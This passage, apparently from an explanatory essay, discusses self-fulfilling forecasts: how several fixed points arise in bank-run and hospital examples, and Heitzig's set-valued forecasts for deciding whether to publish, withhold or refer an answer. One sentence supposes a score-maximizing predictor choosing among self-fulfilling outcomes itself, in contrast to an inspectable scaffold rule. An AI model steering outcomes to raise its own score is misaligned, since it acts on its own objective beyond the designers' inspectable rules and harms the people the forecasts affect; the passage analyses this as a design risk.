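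Even if fixed points exist, there may be several, and something has to select one. In the bank-run example, retraining could lead to 0.1 or 0.9 depending on the first forecast, so which model the developers happened to release first might determine the selection. A predictor that maximized its score would select one itself, while a scaffold would follow its designers' rule. Of these, only the scaffold's rule can be inspected before anyone reads the forecast. In the hospital example with blurred forecasts, there is only one fixed point, but 667 patients die, so a self-consistent forecast can still lead to a bad decision.

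When the answer is a set of numbers, the outcome depends on how people use it. Heitzig's method gives the set containing 20 and 90 percent whether the hospital gives the care when any number in the set is above 70 percent or only when every number is. Under the first rule, the hospital gives the care and 200 patients die, while under the second it withholds the care and 900 die. In either case, doctors learn the two possible risks but not which action leads to which. Separate forecasts for each action contain the same two numbers and also show doctors which action has the lower risk.

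Sets may be more useful for deciding whether to publish an answer. Heitzig suggests that a system with a range of estimates for the risk of harm could publish the answer, withhold it or refer the case to someone else. With a limit of 5 percent, for example, it could publish the answer for a range of 1 to 3 percent, withhold it for 7 to 12 percent, and ask a person to decide for 2 to 12 percent.
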